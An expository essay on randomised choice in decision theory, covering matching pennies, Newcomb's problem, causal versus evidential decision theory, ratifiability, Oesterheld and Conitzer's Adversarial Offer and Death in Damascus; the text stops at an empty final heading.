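# Deciding without unpredictable randomness

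## What a coin flip does for a decision-maker

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and for many of those choices its advice is to pick at random. The usual example is matching pennies. Ann and Bob each put a coin on the table, heads or tails up, and reveal them together. Ann wins both coins if they match, and Bob wins both if they differ. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If Ann settles on either heads or tails and Bob foresees it, he plays the opposite and she loses. If she tosses her coin and plays whatever comes up, Bob can't foresee her choice, so she wins half the time whatever he does, and her average result is 0.

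Only an even toss protects her completely. Write p for the chance that Ann plays heads and q for the chance that Bob does. Her expected result is

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

At p = ½ the first bracket is zero, so Bob's play makes no difference. At p = ¾, if Bob knows Ann's habit, he plays tails every time (q = 0), and she averages −½.

Game theorists call "play heads" a pure strategy, because it picks one act for certain. "Play heads with probability ½ and tails with probability ½" is a mixed strategy, or mixture. A die, a phone's number generator, or a haphazard count in the head will do as well as a coin, so long as Bob cannot guess the result better than chance. Unpredictability is therefore relative to a person. A die rolled behind a screen is unpredictable to a player who cannot see it, but not to one who can. In *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman (2020)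 adds that a person mixes only if she chooses to be less certain of her own act than she could be. Someone who has not yet thought about tomorrow's lunch is not mixing, even though she does not know what she will order.

The advice to toss is based on the assumptions that Ann has a coin, that using it has no downside for her, and that using it does not change the game. These assumptions can fail in ordinary ways, and decision theorists disagree about what a person should do when they do.

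### Predictors, and two theories of choice

A predictor is someone who forecasts your choice and acts on that forecast before you choose. Bob, who plays tails because he expects heads, is a weak predictor. Philosophers usually have in mind a stronger one, from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which a being offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. The being has already predicted your choice, and it put the million in box B if and only if it expected you to take only that box. Its predictions are extremely accurate.

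Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value, holding fixed what you cannot influence. The contents of box B are already fixed. If x is the probability that box B contains $1,000,000, taking box B alone has an expected value of x · $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever x is, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

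Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected outcome, given that you perform it. If the being is right 99 times in 100, someone who takes only box B should expect $990,000, and someone who takes both boxes should expect $11,000, so an evidential decision theorist takes only box B.

Causal and evidential theorists disagree about what "if I do this" should mean when a person is deciding. Allan Gibbard, who sides with the causal view, illustrates the danger he sees in the evidential reading with an arithmetic test in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992). A man has won prizes of $58 and $67 and will collect them only if he marks the right total. He is slow at sums but always correct. Before he adds, he can truly think, "if I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130". He would be a fool to mark $130 for that reason. An evidential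 theorist can reply that the man is reliable only when he reaches a total by adding, not when he picks one because he likes it. The being in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, stays accurate whatever the chooser's reasons are.

Some causal decision theorists also want a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best by CDT once you know you are making it. Taking both boxes meets this condition, but taking only box B doesn't, because someone who knows she will do that expects to find the million there and would get another $1,000 by taking box A too. If Bob can predict Ann's choice, tossing a fair coin is ratifiable for her but neither pure strategy is. When she knows she will play heads, for example, she expects him to play tails and would rather play tails herself.

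### Why expected utility gives no reason to toss

Without an opponent, a decision-maker has little reason to toss a coin. Zollman describes a traveller who must book either a short itinerary with a tight connection or a long one with time to spare. She puts the chance of a delay at 0.2. The short trip is worth 1 to her if she makes the connection and 0 if she misses it. Suppose the long trip is worth 0.6 if the short one would have worked, because she will regret not taking it, and 0.9 if it would not. The short trip then has an expected value of 0.8, and the long trip has 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Tossing a fair coin between them has an expected value of 0.73, the average of the two, which is better than booking the long trip but worse than booking the short one.

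The general rule is that the value of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the values of its acts. For a mixture M that gives act a₁ the probability p₁, act a₂ the probability p₂, and so on up to aₙ,

V(M) = p₁V(a₁) + p₂V(a₂) + … + pₙV(aₙ).

The value of a mixture, V(M), is the probability-weighted average of the values V(aᵢ) of its acts, so it is at most V*, the value of the best act in the mixture. It equals V* only when every act that the mixture might select is worth V*. An expected-utility maximiser therefore never strictly prefers a mixture to its best act. She can be willing to toss a coin, but only between acts of equal value.

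Even if the decision-maker thinks the two trips are equally good, she has no reason to want a coin or to pay for one. A fair coin, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and no coin at all are equally good to her. People who use a coin to settle a tie usually want a fair one, and this theory doesn't explain why. If she does toss a coin, she won't regret the result, since she already thought either trip was as good as the toss.

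Some other rules of choice do not obey the formula. Suppose someone knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.7, and judges each option by its lowest expected value within that range. She can bet on rain or on a dry day, and wins 1 if she is right. The bet on rain has a worst case of 0.2 and the bet on a dry day has 0.3. A fair coin toss between the bets is worth 0.5 whatever the chance of rain, so she strictly prefers to toss. Zollman finds such preferences odd because, when the coin lands on "rain", she holds a bet that is worth 0.2 by her rule and would like to toss again. He raises a similar complaint against Lara Buchak's theory of risk, in which a person may give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility would.

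### Why games need mixtures anyway

Many games have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Matching pennies has no such equilibrium because, in each of the four possible outcomes, the loser would have won by turning their coin over. If both players may toss their coins, then tossing is an equilibrium. When Bob tosses a fair coin, heads and tails are each worth 0 to Ann on average, so she can do no better than toss hers, and the same is true for Bob. John Nash proved in 1950 that, under weak conditions, every game has an equilibrium if its players may randomize.

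In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a minimum expected result, and no other strategy guarantees a higher one. By tossing a coin, Ann secures an expected result of 0 even if Bob knows her strategy. Zollman reports that the professional poker player Annie Duke, playing Erik Seidel, found that he adapted to changes in her game faster than she could adapt to his. She switched to a strategy that limited her maximum loss, and beat him. However, a person who simply maximises expected utility acts on her best estimate of what the opponent will do and attaches no special importance to a guarantee.

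So the averaging formula still applies inside the game. If Ann is sure that Bob is tossing a fair coin, playing heads for certain is worth 0 to her, and so is every mixture of heads and tails. Her equilibrium strategy is one of infinitely many best replies. Gibbard calls such a strategy weakly self-ratifying, because a player who knows she is following it will think no alternative better and many just as good. He finds this strange and admits he is not sure what to say about it.

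Tossing a coin seems partly less strange if its purpose is to limit what Bob can know about Ann's choice. If Ann could play heads for certain with no risk of Bob foreseeing it, she would be just as well off, as Zollman remarks of a similar case. Richard Bellman and David Blackwell found an example in poker in 1949. A player can follow a fixed rule, bluffing on certain losing cards and never on others, and still look like a random bluffer to an opponent who cannot see the card. Gibbard suggests interpreting the equilibrium itself this way. Dick and Jane may each play a pure strategy, and may even be incapable of randomising, as long as each holds the right probabilities about the other. This works only while Dick cannot tell which kind of Jane he is facing.

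If Bob can foresee any fixed choice of Ann's but not how a coin will land, she gets −1 for heads, −1 for tails, and 0 on average for a toss. The toss is therefore worth more than the average of −1 that the formula gives, and an evidential decision theorist would toss. A causal decision theorist assumes that Bob's coin is already in place, with some probability q of being heads. She values heads at 2q − 1 and tails at 1 − 2q. One of these is always at least 0, the value of the toss, so she never strictly prefers to toss. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about a buyer in their Adversarial Offer, a sale designed to take money from predictable followers of CDT.

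All of this can happen without an opponent. Gibbard imagines that smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and that the same gene makes people reckless in this particular choice. If a person who enjoys smoking decides to smoke, she learns that she probably has the gene and ought to stop. If she decides to abstain, she learns that she could probably have smoked safely. Neither decision is ratifiable, but some intermediate chance of smoking is. According to Gibbard, this problem arises whenever a choice is evidence about something it cannot affect.

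### Four conditions and the situations that break them

The averaging formula is a special case. Let s stand for what the other party does, and c for the cost of using a coin. Written out in full, the value of a toss is

V(toss) = Σᵢ pᵢ Σₛ P(s | the coin selects aᵢ) · u(aᵢ by coin, s) − c.

In words: for each act the coin might select, take the chance of each thing the other party might do, multiply by how good the result would be, add everything up and subtract the cost. This reduces to the plain average on four conditions:

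- The coin is available in time and free, so that tossing is an option at all and c is zero.
- Nobody reacts to the use of a coin as such, so that an act is worth the same whether a person picks it outright or lets a coin select it.
- The other party's act does not depend on how you decide, so that the chances of s are the same for heads, for tails and for a toss.
- The other party cannot foresee the result, so that the chances of s are the same however the coin lands.

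An online argument produced a list of ordinary situations in which these conditions fail. The Adversarial Offer assumes that the buyer has no coin that the seller cannot predict. After the paper appeared in January 2021, Caspar Oesterheld presented it on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and a reader who teaches game theory replied that in the buyer's place he would flip a fair coin. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that if game theory has no advice for people without a coin, that is a defect in game theory. The discussion then turned to the objection that coins are everywhere and that any phone can produce pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed rule computes from a starting value. Kokotajlo listed four circumstances in which these do not help. You may have to decide too quickly to toss anything. Someone watching may treat you differently if you leave the choice to chance. The other party may be logically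 entangled with you, meaning that your choices go together because you both run the same or similar reasoning, and randomising would break that link. Or your opponent may be clever enough to predict the coin itself. He granted that such situations arise daily but seldom in decisions that matter, and how much they should count in judging a decision theory is disputed.

A decision-maker in a hurry has no coin to flip. Against a Bob who foresees fixed choices, Ann gets −1 without a coin, where she could have had 0 with one. Zollman's traveller loses nothing without a coin, because the weather does not depend on her booking and flipping a coin could at best do as well as choosing her favourite option.

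The condition that nobody reacts to the coin fails when an onlooker cares whether it is tossed. Zollman describes a host who offers a guest one large cookie and one small one. The host will think the guest greedy for taking the large one and absurdly modest for taking the small one, but will think better of him if he sees him toss a coin to choose. The toss earns the guest a good opinion that neither cookie could, so its value is not an average of the values of the other two choices. The reaction can also be hostile. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a seller who empties the boxes on seeing the buyer pull out a coin, so a buyer who tosses pays for an empty box.

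If the other party reasons as you do, their act depends on how you decide. Suppose two copies of one person are in separate rooms, each with a left and a right button, and each is paid 1 if they press the same one. If the copies reason identically and settle on a button, they match and each gets 1. If each tosses her own coin, they match half the time and each can expect ½, whereas the formula would give 1. The coins hurt the copies by removing the dependence that lets them match. The other party's act also depended on how Ann decided in her game against the predictor, so the formula's independence condition failed there too, but that dependence was harmful and the coin helped by removing it.

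A coin flip protects a player only if the opponent cannot predict it. If Bob knows how Ann's penny will land, he plays the other side, and her toss is worth −1, the same as a fixed choice. Pseudo-random numbers carry this risk because anyone who has both the rule and the starting value can predict them. Gibbard illustrates this with ampeh, a game that girls in Ghana play. Both players clap twice and jump, landing on one foot, and one of them tries to match the other's foot. He imagines two robots playing it, each able to read the other's program. They cannot both predict each other in time, because one would then always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. At least one of them therefore lacks the reasoning power to predict the other before the second clap. But a powerful enough observer could predict them both, including their pseudo-random steps.

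The timing of the prediction also matters. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and an oracle sends Death to the city where it expects to find her. She survives half the time if she tosses a coin to choose and the oracle can read her mind only before the toss. Zollman points out that if the oracle can still read her mind after the coin has landed, she will be unhappy with the result as soon as she sees it and will want to toss again.

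## How a predictable buyer loses money without a coin

The traveller in Death in Damascus has no safe option, so her death is weak evidence against the theory she used to choose. A causal decision theorist has a similar excuse in Newcomb's problem. He takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000, while people who take only one usually get $1,000,000, but he can reply that the million was never available to him, and he has still gained money. Oesterheld and Conitzer devised the Adversarial Offer to remove this excuse. In it, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) could keep all his money by walking away, but he hands some of it over anyway.

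A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, at $1 each. A buyer who cares only about his average winnings may buy one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do, and she put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them know these rules, and both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin, or at least none that she can't predict. His gain or loss depends on what he does and on what she expected:

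| The seller expected him to | He buys B1 | He buys B2 | He buys nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | $0 |
| buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | $0 |
| buy nothing | +$2 | +$2 | $0 |

### What each side expects

Whichever box the buyer chooses, it holds $3 only if the seller mispredicted his choice, which has probability 0.25. She collects $1 and gives up an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so on average she gains $0.25 per sale and the buyer loses the same amount. An evidential decision theorist would expect this loss from buying either box, so he would buy nothing.

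A causal decision theorist holds the contents of the boxes fixed, because nothing he does today can change them. Let p₁ be his probability that the seller expected him to buy B1, p₂ the same for B2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. These add up to 1. B1 has money in it if she expected B2 or nothing, and B2 has money in it if she expected B1 or nothing, so

P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀.

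The probabilities total at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1. He expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it, so he does.

Whatever the buyer believes about the boxes, and however he came to believe it, some box will look like a bargain. This is true whether he thinks B1 is almost certainly empty or has no idea which box is full. He also knows how accurate the seller is. Once he has paid and seen which box he chose, he thinks it is empty with probability 0.75 and values it at $0.75, so he agrees with the seller about the deal. He could have foreseen this change of mind before he paid.

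None of the buyer's pure options is ratifiable. If he knows he will take B1, he thinks that B1 is probably empty and that B2 holds money with probability at least 0.75, so he expects to gain at least $1.25 by taking B2. The same reasoning applies, with the boxes swapped, if he knows he will take B2. If he knows he will walk away, he should think the seller probably predicted that and filled both boxes, so he expects to gain at least $1.25 by taking either one. A theory that permits only ratifiable choices therefore permits none of these options, including walking away.

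### How small an edge is enough

A natural reply is that nobody can predict a careful buyer three times in four. The seller doesn't need to. A causal decision theorist always buys one of the boxes, so even a seller who picks between them at random will be right half the time. Suppose she does slightly better and is right with probability ½ + e, and let X be the prize she puts in the box she expects him to leave. The buyer finds the prize with probability ½ − e, so the seller's average profit is

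1 − (½ − e)X,

which is positive as long as X is less than 2/(1 − 2e). The buyer thinks that one of the boxes is worth at least ½X, so he is sure to see a gain whenever X is more than 2. Any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2e) therefore tempts him and makes money for her.

With accuracy 0.75, the range runs from $2 to $4, with the original $3 prize in the middle. With accuracy 0.55, it runs from $2 to about $2.22. If the prize is $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least 5 cents, and the seller makes an average of 5.5 cents a sale. Even with accuracy 0.51, she can offer $2.02 and make about a cent a sale. The range is empty only when e is zero, so a causal decision theorist is safe from such sellers only if they can't predict the choice better than chance.

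People are seldom that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point to rock-paper-scissors, in which most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. One online program that looks for such patterns had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. Its visitors had no money at stake and may not have been trying hard, but the seller needs only a small part of that edge. Prediction is even easier if the buyer is a deterministic program and she has its code, because she can run a copy and see which box it picks.

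A defender of CDT might answer that anyone so predictable isn't really following CDT, since a proper follower would outthink the seller or act too erratically for her to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory. It would mean that no deterministic program can follow CDT when someone else has its code, even if it faithfully compares causal expected values.

### The same bet in rock-paper-scissors

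In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, the AI researcher Paul Christiano restated the problem as a bet that someone might actually meet. An acquaintance offers you a round of rock-paper-scissors. If you win you get $6, if you lose you pay $5, and a tie costs nothing. The odds look generous, but you know from experience that you beat this person only 30 per cent of the time and lose 40 per cent of the time. On average, a round brings you

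0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20.

You can throw rock, paper or scissors, or decline to play. Judging by the record you should decline, and an evidential decision theorist does.

A causal decision theorist asks what each throw would earn against the move the opponent is about to make, which she can't influence. Let r, p and s be her probabilities that the opponent will throw rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, and so on round the circle, so the three throws are worth

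- rock: 6s − 5p
- paper: 6r − 5s
- scissors: 6p − 5r

The values of the three throws add up to (6 − 5)(r + p + s), which is 1 whatever the three probabilities are. Their average is therefore $1/3, so at least one throw always looks like a gain of $1/3 or more, and she plays.

Suppose the record holds for each of her throws separately, and she is about to throw rock. The opponent then throws paper with probability 0.4, and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each. Against that mixture, rock is worth −$0.20, paper $0.30 and scissors $0.90. If she notices what she is about to do, she will want to switch to scissors. But once she has settled on scissors, the same calculation gives paper the highest expected value, and once she has settled on paper, it gives rock the highest. Each switch looks like an improvement to her, but she still loses 20 cents a round on average.

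Christiano's bet has the same structure as the boxes, but nobody has to fill them the day before, and the opponent needs only a modest feel for the player's habits, not a theory of her mind. In his example, the opponent wins a third more often than he loses, which is a smaller edge than the online program's. If a third of the program's rounds are ties, someone playing against it at Christiano's stakes would lose about 52 cents a round.

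### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about which averages matter. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a Dutch book, a set of deals that guarantees a loss. They considered letting the buyer return his box for a small fee once he regretted buying it, but a buyer who foresaw the return might not buy at all. So they offered the extra deal before the sale instead.

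The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether he will accept, and he cannot bind himself on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. If he turns down both deals, he loses nothing.

A buyer who knows he follows CDT can work out on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, even if he can't yet tell which. He also knows that the box he buys will hold $3 with probability only 0.25. His expected loss from Tuesday's sale is therefore $0.25, so he pays $0.20 to avoid it, and he would pay any fee below $0.25. An evidential decision theorist would also pay on Monday if he expected to follow CDT on Tuesday.

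A third party can make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller closed. The seller then has exactly the same information as the buyer, and the buyer still pays. This answers the objection that the scheme isn't a proper Dutch book because the seller knows something the buyer doesn't.

A causal decision theorist can lose money because he values his own acts differently at different times. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains this with two cases from the philosopher Jack Spencer, who devised the first with Ian Wells. In the Frustrater, you may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes, A and B, that hold $100 between them. A predictor has put all the money in box B if he expected you to take A, all of it in A if he expected you to take B, and $50 in each if he expected you to take the envelope. By causal decision theory,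 the boxes are worth $50 on average, so at least one of them always looks better than the envelope. In Two Rooms, you first choose between a room where you get $35 and a room where you face the Frustrater. At that point you forecast your later choice as you would any other event, and you value it by how likely the predictor is to have foreseen it. If he is right 90 per cent of the time and his errors are split equally, a person who takes a box can expect $7.50. So a causal decision theorist takes the $35, although the other room has an envelope with $40 in it.

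The same gap appears even when almost no time passes. Abram Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) adds side bets to Death in Damascus. As the traveller chooses her city, she can pay 1 unit of value for a bet that pays 3 if she survives. She thinks she has an even chance of surviving, so she buys the bet, expecting to gain half a unit. Right after she chooses, someone offers her half a unit if she agrees to pay 3 if she survives. She now expects to die, so she accepts. The two payments of 3 cancel, leaving her half a unit poorer whether or not Death finds her. In Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay*, a person can take one of two boxes now, or take $1,000 and choose between the same boxes five minutes later. One box holds $1,000,000 and the other nothing, and a brain scan has already determined which she will end up taking. Ahmed argues that a follower of CDT turns down the free $1,000 and can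 foresee that she gains nothing by doing so.

Causal decision theorists can answer some complaints of this kind. Before the being in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction, a follower of CDT would pay to commit himself to taking only box B. After the prediction, he would take both boxes if he were still free to. He has a reason to change his mind, because he can no longer affect what is in box B. Evidential decision theorists can't fairly object, because they would do the same if both boxes were transparent. They would pay beforehand to commit themselves to taking one box, but would take both once they had seen the contents.

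This answer doesn't cover the opt-out. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, and between Monday and Tuesday the buyer neither loses influence over the boxes nor learns anything about them. The only change is that on Monday he is forecasting his choice and on Tuesday he is making it. Oesterheld and Conitzer advise caution about judging a theory by a series of choices, and a defender could reject Dutch books as a test altogether. Many would find that awkward, since some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books. Even then, the original offer, which involves a single choice, would still cost the buyer $0.25 on average.

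### What an unpredictable coin is worth

Now suppose the buyer has a fair coin whose result the seller can't guess. He buys B1 on heads and B2 on tails. If she filled only one box, he finds the $3 half the time, so his $1 purchase returns $1.50 on average, a gain of $0.50. If she filled both, he gains $2. The coin therefore turns his average loss of $0.25 a purchase into an average gain of at least $0.50.

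In rock-paper-scissors, he can roll a die and assign two faces to each throw. He then wins a third of the time, loses a third and ties a third, whatever the opponent does. The opponent's skill at spotting habits no longer helps, and the generous odds give him an average gain of ($6 − $5)/3, or $1/3, per game.

The box buyer's coin doesn't have to be exactly fair. If it favours one box and the seller knows this, she will leave that box empty, and he will find the $3 only when the coin lands on the other one. He still breaks even as long as the less likely box comes up at least a third of the time. This agrees with the edge formula, by which a seller with a $3 prize makes money only if she predicts correctly more than two times in three. The coin helps him less if she can partly predict it, and may not help at all if she punishes him for using it.

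The coin also helps only if he tosses it, and a causal decision theorist never strictly prefers to toss it, just as Ann didn't strictly prefer to toss her penny. If he thinks B1 is slightly more likely to be full, he buys B1 without tossing the coin. The seller can encourage this by always adding a cent to B1.

Radford Neal, a statistician who defends CDT, thinks such a buyer may randomise without meaning to. His paper *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) develops the idea for Newcomb insurance, a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the chooser also bets on whether the prediction was right. Neal imagines giving her a display that shows her current choice, a button that switches it, and a bell that rings ten minutes before the choice becomes final. She cannot see how much time is left or judge it to within a few seconds. Each tentative choice makes the other look better, so a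 causal decision theorist keeps pressing the button. Her final choice depends on the exact timing of her presses, which a stray thought or an uncomfortable chair might shift, so her reasoning acts as a kind of mental coin. Neal concludes that forbidding randomising in that problem amounts to forbidding CDT, and he suggests finding out whether the argument extends to the Adversarial Offer.

Dithering would protect a buyer less against the seller of boxes than against the predictor in Newcomb insurance. That predictor must be right more than three times in four, so a moderately erratic chooser can defeat him. The seller can set her prize to profit from any accuracy above one half, so she would gain from a buyer whose dithering came out slightly more often on one side. CDT as usually stated also doesn't require dithering. It requires the buyer to take the option that looks best given his beliefs,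 and someone who does this at once, without asking what his own inclination reveals, has followed the rule and is easy to predict.

### Repairs that do without a coin

A buyer who follows causal decision theory and has no coin must change the theory to avoid losing money. One proposal, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call policy-CDT, is to choose whole policies instead of single acts. On Tuesday the buyer carries out the plan he would have liked to commit himself to on Monday. He compares four plans: paying to opt out, buying B1, buying B2, and buying nothing. Buying nothing is $0.20 better than opting out whatever is in the boxes, so he never pays the fee and the Dutch book fails.

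But policy-CDT changes nothing in the original offer, which has only one moment of choice. It doesn't make him walk away in the longer version either. The boxes are already full or empty on Monday, so one of the plans to buy still looks best to him. He buys a box on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average, 5 cents more than the man who paid to stay out.

Policy-CDT is also hard to state in general. Suppose it means following the plan you would have chosen just before your first decision. On Thursday a woman decides whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday the being from Newcomb's problem scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces its boxes. Before the peppermint decision she could still have influenced the scan, so she would have planned to take one box, and on Saturday she takes one. If she hadn't had that decision to make, her first decision would have come after the scan and she would have taken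 both boxes. Hardly any causal decision theorist will want her choice of boxes to depend on whether she had earlier made a decision about a peppermint. It is also unclear how policy-CDT applies if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, answers the Monday offer for him. If they use ordinary CDT she pays the $0.20, and Oesterheld and Conitzer don't see what policy-CDT should tell the couple to do. *A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) offers another version, which removes the mismatch between present and future acts and avoids the wasteful choice in Two Rooms.

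Solomon's own suggestion is risk aversion. He uses Lara Buchak's theory, in which a person values an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding the possible improvements, each weighted by a function of its probability. A cautious person might square the probability. In the Frustrater, if she gives probability ½ to the predictor having expected the envelope and ¼ to each box, each box is worth $31.25 to her, so she takes the $40 envelope. Solomon doesn't claim that caution always leads to this choice, which depends on her beliefs and how cautious she is.

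The same calculation gives mixed results in the Adversarial Offer. After subtracting the price, a box that is full with probability P is worth 3P² − 1 to such a buyer. If he thinks each box is as likely to be full as empty, that is −$0.25, and he walks away. But once he is sure he will walk away, he should think the seller probably foresaw it and filled both boxes. That raises P to 0.875 and the value of a box to about $1.30, so he wants to buy again. A more accurate seller can also overcome his caution with a larger prize. If she is right nine times in ten, she can offer $5, which always makes at least one box look worth at least $0.25 more than its price, and still make $0.50 on the sale on average.

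Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. The buyer may have no good grounds for a single probability that B1 is full. He could instead keep a range of probability distributions, including some on which B1 is probably empty and some on which B2 is, and judge each option by its worst expected return, as the bettor on rain did. If the probability of money in a box goes as low as 0.25, the worst expected return from buying that box is −$0.25. Buying nothing always returns $0, so he buys nothing. On Monday he can foresee this and has no reason to pay the fee. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every distribution in his range.

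This repair gives up the principle that a person should accept at least one of two opposite bets if the terms are good enough. Anyone who maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution follows this principle, and the seller relies on it, since the two boxes are roughly opposite bets: whenever one is empty, the other is full. The philosopher Seamus Bradley has argued that a person with imprecise probabilities may reasonably refuse both bets.

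The buyer avoids the loss mainly because of the worst-case rule, however. Isaac Levi proposed a different rule for people with a range of probabilities, which permits any option that is best on at least one distribution in the range. Buying nothing is not best by CDT on any distribution, so a causal decision theorist who follows Levi's rule still buys a box. The range must also be wide enough. If a buyer's probabilities for each box run only from 0.4 to 0.6, his worst-case expected gain is $0.20, so he buys. To be safe against every prize that would give the seller a profit, he needs a range that reaches down to the seller's error rate, which is the number an evidential decision theorist would have used.

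Worst-case reasoning has other drawbacks, since it can lead a person to turn down free information, but it does give the buyer a use for a coin. On every distribution in his range, the two boxes' chances of being full add up to at least 1, so choosing between them with a fair toss has a worst-case expected gain of $0.50. He therefore buys a box if he can toss a coin, though he would otherwise buy neither.

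## What the main decision theories say when a coin is available

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) never strictly prefers to toss a coin, even when tossing it would stop him from losing money to the seller of boxes. Death in Damascus raises the same difficulty with a life at stake, and philosophers have used it both to attack and to defend CDT's treatment of coins.

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) takes the story from Somerset Maugham. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their meeting was to be in Aleppo. To turn this into a decision problem, Gibbard and Harper suppose that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable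 predictions made weeks ahead. A person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in. Whichever city the man goes to, he will see being there as strong evidence that the book lists it.

Suppose the traveller values survival at $1,000 and death at $0, and Death almost never predicts her location wrongly. An evidential decision theorist expects about $0 in either city, so a minor difference, such as comfort, can settle her choice. A causal decision theorist finds neither choice ratifiable, because whether she decides to stay in Damascus or leave, she then expects Death in the city she has chosen and would rather be in the other.

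### A coin for a dollar

Arif Ahmed added a coin to the story in 2014. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) discusses a version in which the traveller can go to either city for free, or pay $1 for a truly random coin and use it to choose the city. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but can guess how it will land no better than chance.

An evidential decision theorist buys the coin. She expects about $0 if she picks a city herself, and $499 if she pays $1 for the coin, which gives her an even chance of $1,000. She would pay almost $500 for it. She would pay less if Death were less reliable. If he is right with probability a, a city she picks herself is worth (1 − a) × $1,000, so the coin is the better choice at any price below (a − ½) × $1,000. Against a Death who is right six times in ten, she would pay up to $100.

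A causal decision theorist holds Death's location fixed:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Go to Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 |
| Buy the coin | $499 on average | $499 on average |

Let q be her probability that Death is in Damascus. Aleppo is then worth q × $1,000 and Damascus (1 − q) × $1,000. These values add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is $500 or more. The coin is worth $499 whatever q is, so she never buys it. The Adversarial Offer works on the buyer in the same way, because one of two options always looks good enough.

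Ahmed concludes that CDT is false. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, divides Ahmed's argument into three premises: CDT doesn't recommend buying the coin, buying the coin is the only rational choice, and a theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice is wrong. Lu accepts the first and disputes the other two. Soares and Levinstein accept all three and find it hard to believe that even a committed causal theorist would turn down the coin if Death were really coming.

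### Requiring a ratifiable choice

The refusal to pay doesn't tell a causal decision theorist which city to choose. One way to fill the gap is ratificationism, which restricts her to ratifiable options. Richard Jeffrey had introduced ratifiability to handle problems like Newcomb's within his own evidential theory. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, built it into CDT. Write U_A(B) for the causal expected value of B to someone who is sure she will choose A. Then A is ratifiable if and only if

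U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every available option B.

Harper's rule is to pick, from the ratifiable options, the one with the highest causal expected value.

Staying in Damascus fails this test because, once the traveller has decided to stay, staying is worth about $0 to her and leaving about $1,000. Tossing a free and fair coin passes. If she is sure she will toss it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so tossing, staying and leaving are each worth $500 to her. Tossing a biased coin fails, because Harper assumes that Death can foresee the probabilities she uses, though not the result. If she gives Damascus a 60 per cent chance, Death waits there, so she would do better to leave for certain. Harper compares this with a zero-sum game, in which the even mixture guarantees her a 50 per cent chance of survival wherever Death looks.

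A ratificationist must therefore toss the free coin, whereas a causal decision theorist without the extra rule is merely permitted to. But buying a coin isn't ratifiable, because once the traveller is sure she will buy it, buying is worth $499 to her and walking straight to Aleppo is worth $500. If she has no other way to randomise, no option is ratifiable. Harper considers such cases pathological and has no objection to a theory that makes no recommendation in them.

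A game that he borrows from the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows how much can depend on the coin. A very good predictor hides money under three shells, and you may lift one:

- If he expects you to lift shell 1, he puts 10 cents under it.
- If he expects shell 2, he puts $10 under it and $100 under shell 3.
- If he expects shell 3, he puts $20 under it and $200 under shell 2.

Without a coin, only shell 1 is ratifiable, so a ratificationist must settle for 10 cents, although shell 3 would get her $20 even if he foresaw that choice. Suppose instead that she has a device that selects shell 2 two times in three and shell 3 otherwise, and that she thinks his guess follows the same odds, independently of the device's result. Shells 2 and 3 are then each worth about $73 to her, and the mixture is ratifiable. Harper calls this mixture the intuitively rational choice.

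### One round of deliberation

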